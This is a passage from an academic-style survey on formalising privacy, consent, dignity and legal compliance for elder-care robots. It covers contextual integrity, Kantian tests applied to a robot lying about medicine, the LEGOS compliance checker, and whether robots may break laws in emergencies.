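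Barth and colleagues showed that several questions about compliance reduce to standard procedures for temporal logic. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes that they could write norms in first-order logic, which has expressions such as "for every recipient", but enforced them only in propositional logic, which lacks such expressions. Later systems extended enforcement to parts of first-order logic.

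The model also needs somebody to supply the norms. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) observes that the model assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and participants with specific roles, which social networks lack. Private homes often lack them too. When a daughter who is also her father's registered carer visits him, the robot cannot easily tell which role she is in. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) propose translating users' expectations into rules that software can check, and other researchers have surveyed people about which information flows they find appropriate.

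Asking people about current practice risks favouring the status quo, which Radics lists among the concerns about the theory. If staff in a care home routinely discuss residents' falls in the corridor, a robot that learned its norms from them could announce a fall there too. The answer Radics reports is to distinguish what people do from what the context's norms should prescribe, and to compare the values at stake, including autonomy and the prevention of harm.

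Contextual integrity suits a call reporting a fall better than it suits opening the curtains. The call has a sender, a recipient and a message, whereas opening the curtains exposes the user to whoever happens to be outside. A designer can model this exposure as a transmission to unknown recipients, but then it is also unknown whether any condition on the recipient's role is met.

### Consent that changes

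Datta and colleagues give an example policy in which one way to justify sending health information is that the patient consented at some earlier time. Taken literally, a single act of consent would license the flow for ever, because withdrawing consent does not change the fact that the patient once gave it. Their discussion of a US financial privacy law contains the missing condition. The law requires a bank to give customers a chance to opt out before it shares their data, and the bank may share them only if the customer has not since done so. The corresponding condition for consent is

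q consented at some earlier time, and has not withdrawn consent since

Consent can also cover some flows and not others, so it is simplest to treat it as a set of permitted flows, such as fall data to the nurse and heart rate to the doctor. Giving consent adds flows to the set, limiting it removes some, and withdrawing it empties the set. The robot checks the set each time it sends data.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* explains that consent signed once, at installation, is not enough because users' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. Some people feel safer with monitoring, while others refuse it even when it could help them. The paper recommends respecting both choices through visible, reversible settings and simple ways to pause or limit the sensing.

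A change of consent can also arrive in the middle of a task. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, examined this in a body sensor network, which collects a patient's vital signs and sends them to a central hub that looks for health risks. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring. Two rules came into conflict:

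- When outdoor tracking of vital signs starts, the system must be carrying it out within 300 seconds.
- Once the system has applied a partial-consent profile, it must not carry out outdoor tracking.

If the new profile arrives while outdoor tracking is running, continuing violates the patient's consent and stopping defeats the monitoring goal. No available action satisfies both rules, so the controller blocks. Silva Junior and colleagues found this conflict at design time using LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that checks sets of rules, so the result applies to the written rules and not to a device in use.

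Two requirements engineers and the network's own engineer then met to negotiate a repair. The network's engineer ruled out stopping the sensors because this would undermine the system's main function, so the sensors would go on measuring a patient who had withdrawn consent to being measured. The three engineers agreed that under partial consent the system would anonymise the data and change how it transmitted them, and they dropped the restriction on outdoor tracking.

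Whether anonymising the data protects privacy depends on the definition of privacy. Under the knowledge definition, it works only if nobody can tell whose data they are, and that is easy to guess when a hub serves one patient. Under the information-flow definition, the breach remains as long as the hub receives anything that varies with the patient's condition. One option considered was to stop transmission to the hub altogether, which would satisfy this definition. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on whether the patient's consent extends to anonymised collection, but no patient took part in the session.

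The study's formula for consent forbids monitoring with a sensor if consent is full and the patient has not authorised that sensor. It forbids nothing when consent is only partial, so other rules have to protect the patients who have asked for less monitoring.

### Calling for help against a privacy setting

Silva Junior and colleagues describe another conflict that closely resembles the case of the fallen user. One rule requires an alert to a caregiver when the patient's risk is high, and another blocks the alert if the patient has asked for privacy and has not consented to escalation. A designer can resolve it with an emergency exception, which gives the robot a second justification for the call:

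fall data may go to the emergency operator if the user's consent covers this, or if the user is in serious danger and cannot answer

Fisher and colleagues describe a principles layer that decides when to break a rule, and they count such overrides as part of a system's reliability. Even so, the exception should replace the consent condition and leave the other limits in place. The operator needs to know where the user is and that they are not responding, but not a month's record of their bathroom visits. The neighbour is still excluded, although a designer might make a further exception for one who has a key and lives two minutes away.

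HIPAA offers a useful model for what a robot should do after sharing a user's information without consent. A hospital must normally let patients opt out of appearing in its directory. If a patient is in a coma, the hospital may list them without asking, but it must inform them and offer the choice once practicable. A robot could likewise call for help first and, when the user recovers, explain who received what and ask whether the sharing may continue. Datta and colleagues point out that the law sets no fixed deadline because nobody can predict when the patient will be able to answer. A designer can still set a deadline that runs from the user's first coherent reply.

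The exception above does not cover a user who is conscious and says no. Dropping "and cannot answer" would cover them, but would also let the robot override any refusal it considered dangerous. A user could instead agree in advance that the robot should call after a fall even if they object at the time. This agreement needs its own clause, because otherwise the objection would count as withdrawing consent and cancel it.

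"Serious danger" is also a judgement that no sensor can report directly. Datta and colleagues allow a statement to be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the records allow and returns the parts it could not check. They designed it for auditing hospital records after the event, but suggest running it before an action too. It would then report that the action complies, that it does not, or that certain conditions still need checking. For the fallen user, the unchecked condition might be whether they can answer, which the robot can check by asking. The robot needs a default for when its timer runs out, because it cannot leave an unresolved condition for an auditor as a hospital can.

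### Looking in order to protect

To follow a rule about undressed users, the robot has to detect whether the user is undressed, most obviously with a camera. Hiding this from the neighbour may therefore require collecting images of the user, which the robot may store or transmit. The extra intrusion is small for the dressing robot, whose cameras already track the user's limbs, but for a system that only operates the curtains, the rule would add a camera to the bedroom. Processing the images inside the camera and passing on only "dressed" or "undressed" would limit the disclosure, though some users would still object to the camera as a loss of privacy or an affront to their dignity.

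The emergency exception involves a similar trade-off. A robot whose user has paused its sensors cannot detect the fall that would justify overriding the pause. Either one sensor keeps running, and the pause is less complete than the user thought, or the user loses this protection until the pause ends. A pressure mat beside the bed would reveal less than a camera, but it would miss a fall in the kitchen.

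Designers can avoid some sensing by choosing a cruder proxy. The robot could treat the user as undressed from the moment dressing begins until the user says it is finished. This needs no image, but the robot will sometimes refuse to open the curtains for a dressed person who forgot to say they had finished. Closing the curtains at a fixed hour needs only a clock and also passes the noninterference test, but it does not protect someone who undresses in the afternoon, before the curtains close.

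## Human dignity

A bedroom camera that transmits nothing can still offend a user's dignity, because having a machine watch them undress can be degrading. "Dignity" has several meanings, and a designer has to choose one before writing any formula.

### What the word means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dignity* lists a composed bearing, integrity and high rank among the word's meanings. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, writers mostly used the word to mean rank. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 uses it to mean a worth that all people have equally and do not have to earn.

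Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, explain how people can "lose their dignity" in a badly run home even though they have this worth permanently. Nothing a person does or suffers diminishes the worth, but their own conduct, other people's behaviour and the living conditions can do more or less justice to it. A robot can therefore treat a resident as if they had less worth, although it cannot reduce the worth itself.

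Immanuel Kant's ethics turns this worth into the rule that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Because of the word "merely", the rule allows a patient to use a nurse to get dressed, as long as the nurse's interests count too.

In everyday care, people notice dignity mostly when someone humiliates them. Dignity in this sense is a person's standing among others, and a robot harms it by treating them in a way that their community considers debasing. The seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf thought the best answer to an insult was "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself", which appeals to equal worth. But what counts as humiliating depends on the person. One user may resent a robot that uses her first name, while another may find it stiff to be addressed by her title.

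Requiring a robot to respect human dignity need not mean that the robot itself has duties. Laitinen and colleagues compare robots with clocks. A clock ought to show the right time, but the duties that follow belong to clockmakers and sellers. Similarly, a care robot ought to be a machine that does not degrade people, and its engineers, owners and regulators share the responsibility for this. The operator O(a) can have this meaning without any change to the formulas.

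### Dignity, privacy, autonomy and welfare

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety separately, without ranking them or presenting them as mutually exclusive. If dignity means freedom from humiliation, a robot can violate it without violating the others, and vice versa, as these invented cases show.

| Care case | What the robot violates | Why the others are intact |
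|---|---|---|
| Alone with a retired judge, the robot serves the lunch she chose and talks to her as if she were a baby. She is too drowsy to notice. | Dignity | Nobody learns anything about her, she gets what she ordered, and the meal does her good. |
| The robot sends its manufacturer the times of a user's breakfasts without his consent. | Privacy | The data are not degrading, and sending them neither harms him nor changes what he can do. |
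| A user asks for tea at half past three. The robot politely brings it at four, which suits its schedule better. | Autonomy | The delay reveals nothing, does no harm and would humiliate few people. |
| A faulty gripper bruises a user's arm while the robot is carefully following her instructions. | Welfare | The accident shows no contempt, reveals nothing and overrides no decision. |

Real incidents often involve more than one kind of violation. Araiza-Illan and colleagues mention a case that violated both privacy and dignity, in which a robot vacuum cleaner filmed a person using the bathroom and people at the company then spread the footage on social media.

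The cases are harder to separate if dignity means equal worth. Laitinen and colleagues argue that this worth creates duties to protect people's vulnerabilities, support them as agents, and respect them as thinking and feeling beings. In this broad sense, the late tea and the bruised arm also go against dignity. A designer who uses this sense but scores dignity and autonomy separately will therefore count an overruled order twice.

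Dignity requires help as well as restraint. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish violation, which is harming people or blocking their agency, from neglect, which is leaving their needs unmet. A robot could satisfy a rule set made up only of prohibitions by doing nothing, which would be of little use to the resident.

### The "mere means" rule as a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned Kant's rule into a test that a computer can run, and implemented it in HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning. Their model contains:

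- the available actions, and background facts that the agent does not control
- the possible consequences, each with an equation that states what brings it about
- the goals of each action
- the people who matter morally, including the agent
- a record of which actions and consequences affect which people, and whether for better or worse.

One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. For an action a and a person p, the definitions are then:

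means(p): a, or something a causes, affects p and causes a goal of a

end(p): at least one goal of a affects p positively, and no goal of a affects p negatively

a is permitted if, for every person p, means(p) implies end(p)

The rule against using people merely as a means is stricter than a ban on harm. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Everyone gains, but the rule forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals, so he uses her merely as a means. The rule is also more permissive than the principle of double effect, which never allows a bad means to a good end. It allows a person to have a leg amputated to survive, because the person harmed also benefits from the goal.

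### A robot that lies about a tablet

Suppose a patient refuses her medicine but would take a vitamin, and the robot tells her that the tablet is a vitamin. In Lindner and Bentzen's notation, where ":=" means "is true if", the equations could be:

believes it is a vitamin := lie

takes the tablet := believes it is a vitamin

feels better := takes the tablet

The robot's only goal is for the patient to feel better. The lie affects her negatively and brings about the goal, so the robot uses her as a means. The goal benefits her and no goal harms her, so the robot also treats her as an end. The rule therefore permits the lie, just as it permits the amputation. People normally consent to an amputation but not to a lie, and the model does not represent consent.

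Whether the rule permits the lie depends on the robot's goals. If the tablet is a sedative and the robot's goal is a quiet ward, no goal benefits the patient and the rule forbids the lie, even if she also sleeps better. If the designers add "patient sleeps better" to the list of goals, the rule permits the lie again, although the robot says and does the same things. In a model like this, a robot's goals are whatever its designers entered, unlike a person's goals, which are facts about that person that others can get wrong. The designers can therefore make the lie permissible by adding a goal to the list.

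Adding "patient does not find out" as a goal also makes the lie forbidden, because that goal affects the patient negatively. But her ignorance could equally be described as a step towards another goal, and the definitions don't determine which description is right.

A room-mate might overhear the lie and become afraid to take her own tablets. Her fear does not help the robot achieve its goal, so under the definition above she is not a means. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading, in which everyone affected by an action or its consequences is used as a means. The lie is then forbidden unless one of its goals also benefits the room-mate. In the well-known case of diverting a tram so that it kills one person instead of five, the narrow reading permits the diversion and the broad one forbids it. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

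Another gap is that their definition of cause fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose a nurse would have hidden the sedative in the patient's yoghurt if the robot had not lied. The ward would have been quiet anyway, so by their definition the lie did not cause the quiet, and under the narrow reading the robot did not use the patient. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge this limit and point to more sophisticated definitions of causation.

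Doing nothing always passes if it affects no one and has no goal. To rule out standing by while someone drowns, Lindner and Bentzen add that the agent should choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. For the patient who refuses her medicine, this rule favours the lie over leaving her alone. It does not favour honest persuasion over the lie, because both have the same goal and the rule counts only how many people the goals would benefit, not how the agent treats them in pursuing those goals.

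So the rule protects people well from being exploited for someone else's benefit, but poorly from being deceived for their own good, which is the more likely temptation in care.

### Testing the reasons for an action

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (AIES 2018), Hooker and Kim discuss another patient who refuses medicine. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. In earlier work, Michael and Susan Anderson had scored such options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Hooker and Kim illustrate the method with scores of (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying. In the Andersons' work, a learning program then derived a general principle from cases in which ethicists had used their moral intuition to supply the scores and the right answers.

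Hooker and Kim object that irrelevant features of a situation sway people's intuitions, and that professionals do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about professionals is indirect, since the review they cite concerns whether ethicists live up to their own moral beliefs. They also object to the scores. If a company has an innocent manager jailed because this benefits 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit from violating it.

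Their alternative tests the reasons for an action. An "action plan" has the form C ⇒ A, where C is the set of conditions that the agent regards as sufficient reason for doing A. The agent is the programmer, since Hooker and Kim do not regard present machines as having duties. They use quantified modal logic, which here combines "for every agent" with operators for what an agent can rationally believe. An ethical plan has to pass this test of generalisation:

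agent a can rationally believe that this is possible: C(a) and A(a), and every agent x adopts the plan C(x) ⇒ A(x)

For the tablet, C is "the patient refuses the medicine but would take a vitamin" and A is "say it is a vitamin". If every carer did this, patients would stop believing carers about vitamins and the lie would no longer work. The plan fails, although the "mere means" rule permitted it. Olson (2026) uses a similar test in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, which is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. In Olson's example, a false promise to repay money fails because nobody would lend on such promises.

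Both versions assume that patients would learn of the practice. Someone with severe dementia may keep believing the lie however common it becomes, so a plan to deceive only such patients might pass. Hooker and Kim exclude plans that are artificially narrow. For example, an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss cannot defend it as a rare case if he would also use the siren whenever he was late for something important. But this requirement does not exclude the plan of a designer who really would lie only to patients who cannot find out, because the plan states the designer's reasons correctly.

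Under a separate test, a plan violates another agent's autonomy if it interferes with that agent's plan and the conditions of both plans can hold at the same time. Pulling someone out of the path of a car they haven't seen does not violate their autonomy, because they planned to cross only if no car was coming. But the patient plans to refuse this medicine, and the lie defeats that plan in exactly the circumstances she had in mind. If she agreed in advance that carers may disguise her medicine when she is confused, her plan includes that exception, so the lie does not interfere with it.

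Under this test, notifying the supervisor does not in itself violate the patient's dignity, because the patient's wish that the supervisor not know is a preference and not a plan of action. It becomes a violation if the patient loses privileges as a result, unless the patient gave informed consent to this arrangement. Counting only plans makes the test clear, but it also excludes humiliation, such as talking to the retired judge as if she were a baby, which interferes with none of her plans.

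The test also gives the least protection to people with severe cognitive impairment. Hooker and Kim hold that behaviour without a coherent rationale is not action, so interfering with it does not violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. A man with advanced dementia who pushes a spoon away may have no such rationale. If dignity is a worth that everyone has equally and nobody can lose, he has as much claim to respect as anyone else.

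Hooker and Kim acknowledge that the method still requires human judgement. Programmers have to identify their real reasons and decide what it is rational to believe. Hooker and Kim regard these as matters of fact, but they do not define "interference", and deciding what interferes with a person's plans can be as contentious as the intuitions they wanted to avoid.

### Proxies for dignity

Engineers can avoid relying on these theories by writing conditions that a robot can detect. Townsend and colleagues give examples of actions that respect dignity in adult care: using a person's preferred title, keeping sensitive information confidential, letting people make their own tea if they want to, leaving doors open so that they can move about, and helping with religious vestments. Each is specific enough to check, and they cover small indignities that both Kantian tests would miss.

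In the worked example of the dressing robot, however, dignity has no proxy, while being undressed is the proxy for privacy and assent is the proxy for autonomy. Townsend and colleagues list the curtain rule's gains and losses in autonomy, psychological health, privacy and explainability, but not in dignity. The rule therefore protects dignity only where dignity coincides with one of these. It prevents strangers from seeing the user naked through the window, but it does not prevent the robot from leaving him half-dressed in front of a visiting grandson or putting him in a stained shirt, since he then counts as dressed.

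Assent is also a poor proxy for dignity when the robot has deceived the person. If the robot falsely describes a tablet as a vitamin and the patient agrees to take it, the speech recogniser detects a "yes" and the condition is met. A designer could require the robot to describe the tablet truthfully before asking, but would first have to notice the problem, which the proxy does not reveal.

Some failures of dignity do not show in the robot's behaviour. Laitinen and colleagues quote a scene by the ethicist Amanda Sharkey in which an old woman has had no human visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her a tray, tries to talk about the weather and encourages her to eat, before she goes back to stroking a robot seal. The robot is polite, and she is dressed and agrees to eat, but it is wrong that nobody visits her. A robot could count and report the days since the last visit, but the obligation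 to visit belongs to her family or the home. Laitinen and colleagues add that the present alternative may be a hurried nurse who drops off the tray, and that robots which take over heavy work could give nurses more time to talk.

### Whether dignity can be traded

Townsend and colleagues call the curtain rule's exception for high distress a justifiable trade-off. The exception reduces the user's privacy, but if it also harms their dignity, many philosophers would reject the idea of a trade. Kant held that people have no price, only a worth beyond comparison. Laitinen and colleagues conclude that nobody may be sacrificed for the general good and that there are strict limits on how anyone may treat a person. A finite weight on dignity cannot represent these constraints, because a large enough benefit will always exceed it, as in the case of the jailed manager. An infinite weight does not help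 when every option injures someone's dignity, because all the options then score the same.

The objection applies to conditions as well as weights, because a robot could meet every condition on a list, however long, and still handle a person as an object.

One reply is to make dignity a hard constraint. The robot first discards every action that violates anyone's dignity, then compares the benefits of those that remain. Lindner and Bentzen, and Hooker and Kim, all use this order, so in their systems no amount of benefit can justify a forbidden act. But it is hard to decide what the constraint should forbid. If it forbids both exposing the user and overruling her, the robot has no permitted action when an undressed user orders it to open the curtains. Laitinen and colleagues set strict limits, but also say that carers must balance a person's safety against their freedom to act. These positions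 are consistent if carers are weighing different ways of respecting someone's worth, and not the worth itself.

A hard constraint therefore works best for a short list of specific acts, such as exposing an undressed person to strangers or lying about medicine. Duties to provide help and company cannot all be absolute, because a robot's time is limited. But absolutely forbidding exposure would rule out Townsend and colleagues' exception for distress. The robot would have to try something else, such as offering a dressing gown, turning off the lights at night before opening the curtains, or calling a carer. If none of these worked, the curtains would stay closed and the user would remain distressed.

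The other reply is that rules cover only part of dignity, as Townsend and colleagues concede they do for privacy, and that designers should say so openly. Designers would label the curtain rule, for example, "prevents people outside from seeing the user undressed, except in high distress" rather than "protects dignity". From the first label, a care home can tell that its staff are still responsible for handling cases like the visiting grandson and the stained shirt.

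A robot may still not be good enough to use even if its developers are open about the gap. Calinescu and colleagues list human dignity among the values that are hard to turn into requirements, and they expect the work to differ for each application. They recommend halting the project if developers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities that meets people's expectations.

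## Legality

An engineer who wants a care robot to keep within the law has to turn the words of a statute into conditions that software can test. Legislators have already chosen those words, usually with people and organisations in mind, whereas a designer can choose what "dignity" will mean for a robot.

### From statute to formula

Most legal rules that command or forbid something fit one pattern:

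if the conditions hold, and no exception applies, then O(a), within any time limit

The conditions are usually a list of elements that must all be present. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, the philosopher Wright defines murder, in simplified form, as an intentional act that causes a person's death, and applies the prohibition to any act that meets this definition. Because the definition and the prohibition are separate, an engineer can correct the definition after a court ruling without changing the prohibition.

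Exceptions are harder, because they often come from other laws. In one of Wright's examples, a minor has killed someone, and one law requires punishing killers while another forbids punishing minors. An engineer might write "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers". Neither rule then applies to a minor who has killed, so the program reaches no conclusion. A care robot would have the same problem with "send fall data to the ambulance service unless the user has objected" and "withhold the data if the user has objected, unless the user has fallen". Wright's own encoding returns two answers, each recording the rule it overrode, and leaves the choice to a court.

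Temporal logic has an operator for deadlines, but someone has to decide when the clock starts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. If a care robot leaks a video on a Saturday night, the organisation might count as aware when the robot logs the leak, or only when an employee reads the log on Monday.

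Some legal terms, such as "reasonable", have no fixed boundary. Legal theorists call them open-textured, and legislators often choose them because they cannot foresee every case. An engineer can replace such a term with a number, such as "within one hour" for "promptly", which a checker can test but a court may reject. Alternatively, the engineer can keep "reasonable" as a yes-or-no input that a person supplies. This is closer to the law, but any proof then holds only if the person judged correctly.

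### Encoding a duty of accuracy

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Section 11 of Ontario's health privacy law, PHIPA, imposes a similar duty, which *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso et al., 2022) translates into temporal logic. Suppose a care robot keeps a list of its user's medicines and reads it to the emergency operator after the user falls. Applying the translation to this robot involves interpretation at every step.

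1. **Restate the duty.** Feng and colleagues start from a plain version: nobody should access health information that is inaccurate or out of date. The statute asks for reasonable steps to make the information as accurate, complete and current as its purpose requires. The plain version turns a duty to make an effort into a ban on access, and it omits completeness.
2. **Choose the events.** Collect(d, v) means that the system collects item d with value v, and Update(d, v) and Access(d, v) work in the same way. The engineer has to decide which items are health information (the hour at which the user gets up might be) and whether the robot "accesses" the list when it consults its own memory or only when it tells somebody.
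3. **Define the open terms.** Feng and colleagues treat a value as accurate and up to date if it is the last one recorded. If a daughter types in the wrong dose, the formula therefore counts it as accurate. A list that nobody has touched for five years counts as up to date.
4. **Add time.** The result, in words, is:

always, for every item d and value v:
if Access(d, v), then d has had no different value collected or updated since the last Collect(d, v) or Update(d, v)

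5. **Consider an age limit.** To deal with the five-year-old list, a designer could forbid access to anything recorded more than a week ago, a limit that appears elsewhere in Feng and colleagues' example. The statute contains no such number. The robot would also have to withhold an eight-day-old list from an ambulance crew, who would rather have it than nothing, so the limit would need an exception for emergencies.

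The law also binds the organisation that controls the data, but the formula describes only what the system does. A robot could satisfy the formula even if the care company ignored the user's letters about a wrong entry.

### Checking requirements before anyone builds the robot

Feng and colleagues' method tests whether a system's written requirements guarantee that it will obey a law. Let R be the requirements and P the legal property. Both are formulas of metric first-order temporal logic, which combines expressions such as "for every item" with time limits. The tool, called LEGOS, searches for a run that satisfies

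R and not P

A run in which the system follows all its requirements and still breaks the law is a counterexample. If no such run exists, the requirements comply with the law.

No algorithm can answer this question for every formula in the logic. Feng and colleagues therefore consider only properties that a finite run can violate, and they can limit the number of actions in the run. Earlier methods commonly limited the range of values instead, which works poorly for law because legal rules refer to large quantities and periods of years.

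LEGOS starts with no actions and no requirements, and gives two versions of the problem to Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints. The looser version allows new actions. If it has no solution, there is no counterexample of any length. The stricter version allows only the actions collected so far. If it has a solution, LEGOS checks that solution against all the requirements, adds one that the solution violates, and tries again. If only the looser version has a solution, LEGOS adds the actions in that solution. The search ends with a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or the weaker result that none exists within the limit.

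In the main example, a data centre must wait 15 days after collecting an item before accessing it. It may not update an item within a week of collecting or last updating it, and may access only values recorded in the past week. These requirements do not guarantee that the centre meets the accuracy duty, because the weekly limit applies to updates but not to collection. The centre can collect the same item again with a new value and then access the old one. When Feng and colleagues added a ban on collecting an item twice, the requirements did guarantee the duty.

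This would be a bad repair for a care robot. Suppose the robot updates its record of a dose on Monday and the doctor changes the dose on Wednesday. The robot may not collect this data again and may not update it until the following week. On Thursday it reads out the old dose and still complies with the formula, because the requirements have kept the correct dose out of the record.

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS on five systems and 24 properties:

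| System | Requirements | Properties | Properties with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal health records with charges | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Home monitoring of COVID patients | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Approval of business reports | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank transactions | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| NASA air traffic control design | 194 | 6 | 0 |

They ran the 18 properties of the first four systems under four settings, with progressively wider data ranges and longer runs. The 72 trials produced 31 counterexamples, 36 proofs that none existed and five results that held only within the limit. Proofs took a few seconds on a laptop, while counterexamples took from 0.04 seconds to 32 minutes. On the NASA design, LEGOS and nuXmv, an established model checker, both showed that all six properties held.

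The action limit and data range affected the results. Three of the COVID monitoring properties had no counterexample within ten actions, but a higher limit revealed counterexamples of 14 or 16 actions. The business-report property held with the two narrower data ranges and failed with the wider ones. An engineer who reports that a care robot's requirements comply with the law should therefore report these settings too.

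An earlier study, Webster, Fisher and colleagues' *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), checked the decision-making program itself. It used model checking to test an unmanned aircraft's control software, first a simple controller and then a BDI agent, against a small part of the UK's rules of the air. One rule is that two aircraft approaching head-on, "or approximately so", must each turn right if there is a danger of collision. A model checker can prove that an agent turns right whenever it believes a collision threatens, but the open-textured part of the rule is applied when the sensors produce that belief. This kind of check would catch a programming error that Feng and colleagues' method cannot detect, but it would not reveal omissions in the requirements.

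### Whether a robot may break the law

Wright (2022) argues in *Rightful Machines* that law should settle conflicts of duty before ethics does. The argument relies on Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Others may enforce duties of right but not duties of virtue, because people dispute how duties of virtue apply. Since people are equals, only public institutions under laws to which everyone could consent have the authority to impose a solution when people's rights conflict. A robot that breaks such a law to achieve a better outcome therefore imposes its designers' opinion on people who never agreed to it.

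Wright adds that duties of right suit machines because they concern outward conduct, so a machine needs no particular motive to fulfil them, and because they are more precise than ethical duties. The accuracy duty is a counterexample to the claim about precision, since much of it depends on what is "reasonable". Wright holds that public authorities ought to make legal duties precise. Until they do, an engineer who picks a number makes the kind of private decision Wright wants to avoid.

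Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) take the opposite view in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They hold that a robot may break legal or professional rules in exceptional circumstances, such as to save a life, provided engineers can verify that it does so only for justified ethical reasons. In their example, a robot that normally avoids collisions may bump into a person to stop them from falling into a hole. A "consequence engine" simulates each available action and scores the outcome for each party as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision or 10 for a fall. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot keeps to its normal safe actions. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person.

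In earlier experiments, with small robots playing all the parts, the rescuer always diverted a single "human". With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the system on a five-by-five grid and model-checked it. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that, as far as the robot knew, a person never fell if it believed they were in danger and it could reach them safely. The designers, not a legislature, set the rule against collisions, so the work demonstrates one way to control rule-breaking but does not settle whether a robot should break a law.

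Suppose a user falls in the neighbour's garden, and the robot can reach her only by trespassing across a flower bed. Dennis and colleagues' robot would cross. Under Wright's principle, a legal duty outweighs a merely ethical one, so the robot could not cross if its duty to help were only ethical. But Wright also points out that some people have a prior legal duty to act, as parents do towards their own children. A care provider normally has such a duty towards its users, so here two legal duties conflict. Where the law has no rule for which prevails, Wright would minimise violations of rights, so the robot would cross, though its owner may then have to pay for the damage. A passing delivery robot has no duty of care to the user, so in a place with no general duty of rescue, it would not be allowed to trespass.

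When little is at stake, the two views agree. A user might want to keep a visitor's recording a day longer than the law allows because her granddaughter is singing on it. Nobody's safety depends on keeping it, so both robots delete it, even if the user trusts them less afterwards.

Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity for people who break the law to avoid a greater harm. Wright's 2018 thesis, also called *Rightful Machines*, explains that Kant regarded killing an innocent person to save oneself as wrong but impossible to deter, since no punishment is worse than the death the killer already faces. That reasoning does not apply to a robot with no life of its own to save. But a broader defence enacted by a legislature is part of the law, and Wright's encoding can include it as an exception.

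The designer still has to decide whether the defence justifies the act or only excuses it. If it justifies the act, the prohibition, O(not a), no longer applies. If it excuses the act, the prohibition remains in force and the robot has violated it, but the court imposes no penalty. The designer must therefore settle in advance what a court would normally judge afterwards, based on the facts of the case. The same difficulty applies to Dennis and colleagues' robot, because a court might not accept that a fall is two and a half times as bad as a collision.

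Wright argues that a law that violates fundamental rights of freedom, independence or equality creates no duty to obey, while a law that is merely unwise or unfair usually does. If a law ordered care robots to tell the police which residents pray, Wright's robot should disobey. But someone would have to classify the law as a violation of fundamental rights, and people may dispute that as fiercely as any ethical question. If the courts had not yet ruled, the designers would have to decide. The consequence engine handles this case worse. Reporting a prayer causes no collision or fall, so the robot would have no reason to refuse unless its designers had given loss of liberty a score.

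Wright accepts that legitimate legal systems may resolve the same conflict differently. In one example, a self-driving car must hit either five people who are illegally crossing a motorway or one motorcyclist. Where makers must pay for deaths regardless of fault, they would program the car to swerve into the motorcyclist, because one death costs them less than five. Where victims at fault cannot recover damages, makers would program it to continue into the five. Wright considers both legal rules enforceable. But these rules determine who pays, and makers choose how to program the car to save money, so the example does not show that either legal system requires that choice.

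A care robot could apply each country's law by labelling obligations with their source, as it could label the orders of different people. Labels do not help when two laws apply at once, for instance when a robot in one country sends data to an operator in another. Dennis and colleagues' robot could use the same scores everywhere, which would make it consistent but might lead it to break one country's law. Wright's thesis suggests that a separate ethical system could take over where the law leaves a conflict unresolved. Even then, the two views disagree about a robot that could save a life only by breaking a clear and legitimate law.

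### The law in force in December 2026

Calinescu and colleagues list the EU's AI Act and the GDPR as binding on the ALMI robot. The GDPR applies in full, but important parts of the AI Act do not yet apply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope, a trade federation, lists the new deadlines, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, places machinery and medical devices in the group with the later deadline. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that the Act's transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026.

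| Law | Relevance to a care robot | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Health data, consent and accuracy | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | Harmful exploitation of a user's age or disability | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Some biometric functions | 2 December 2027 |
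| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | AI in machinery or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Physical safety, including safety functions that use machine learning | 20 January 2027, as set in 2023 |

On the timetable set in 2023, the older Machinery Directive still governs a robot sold in the EU in December 2026.

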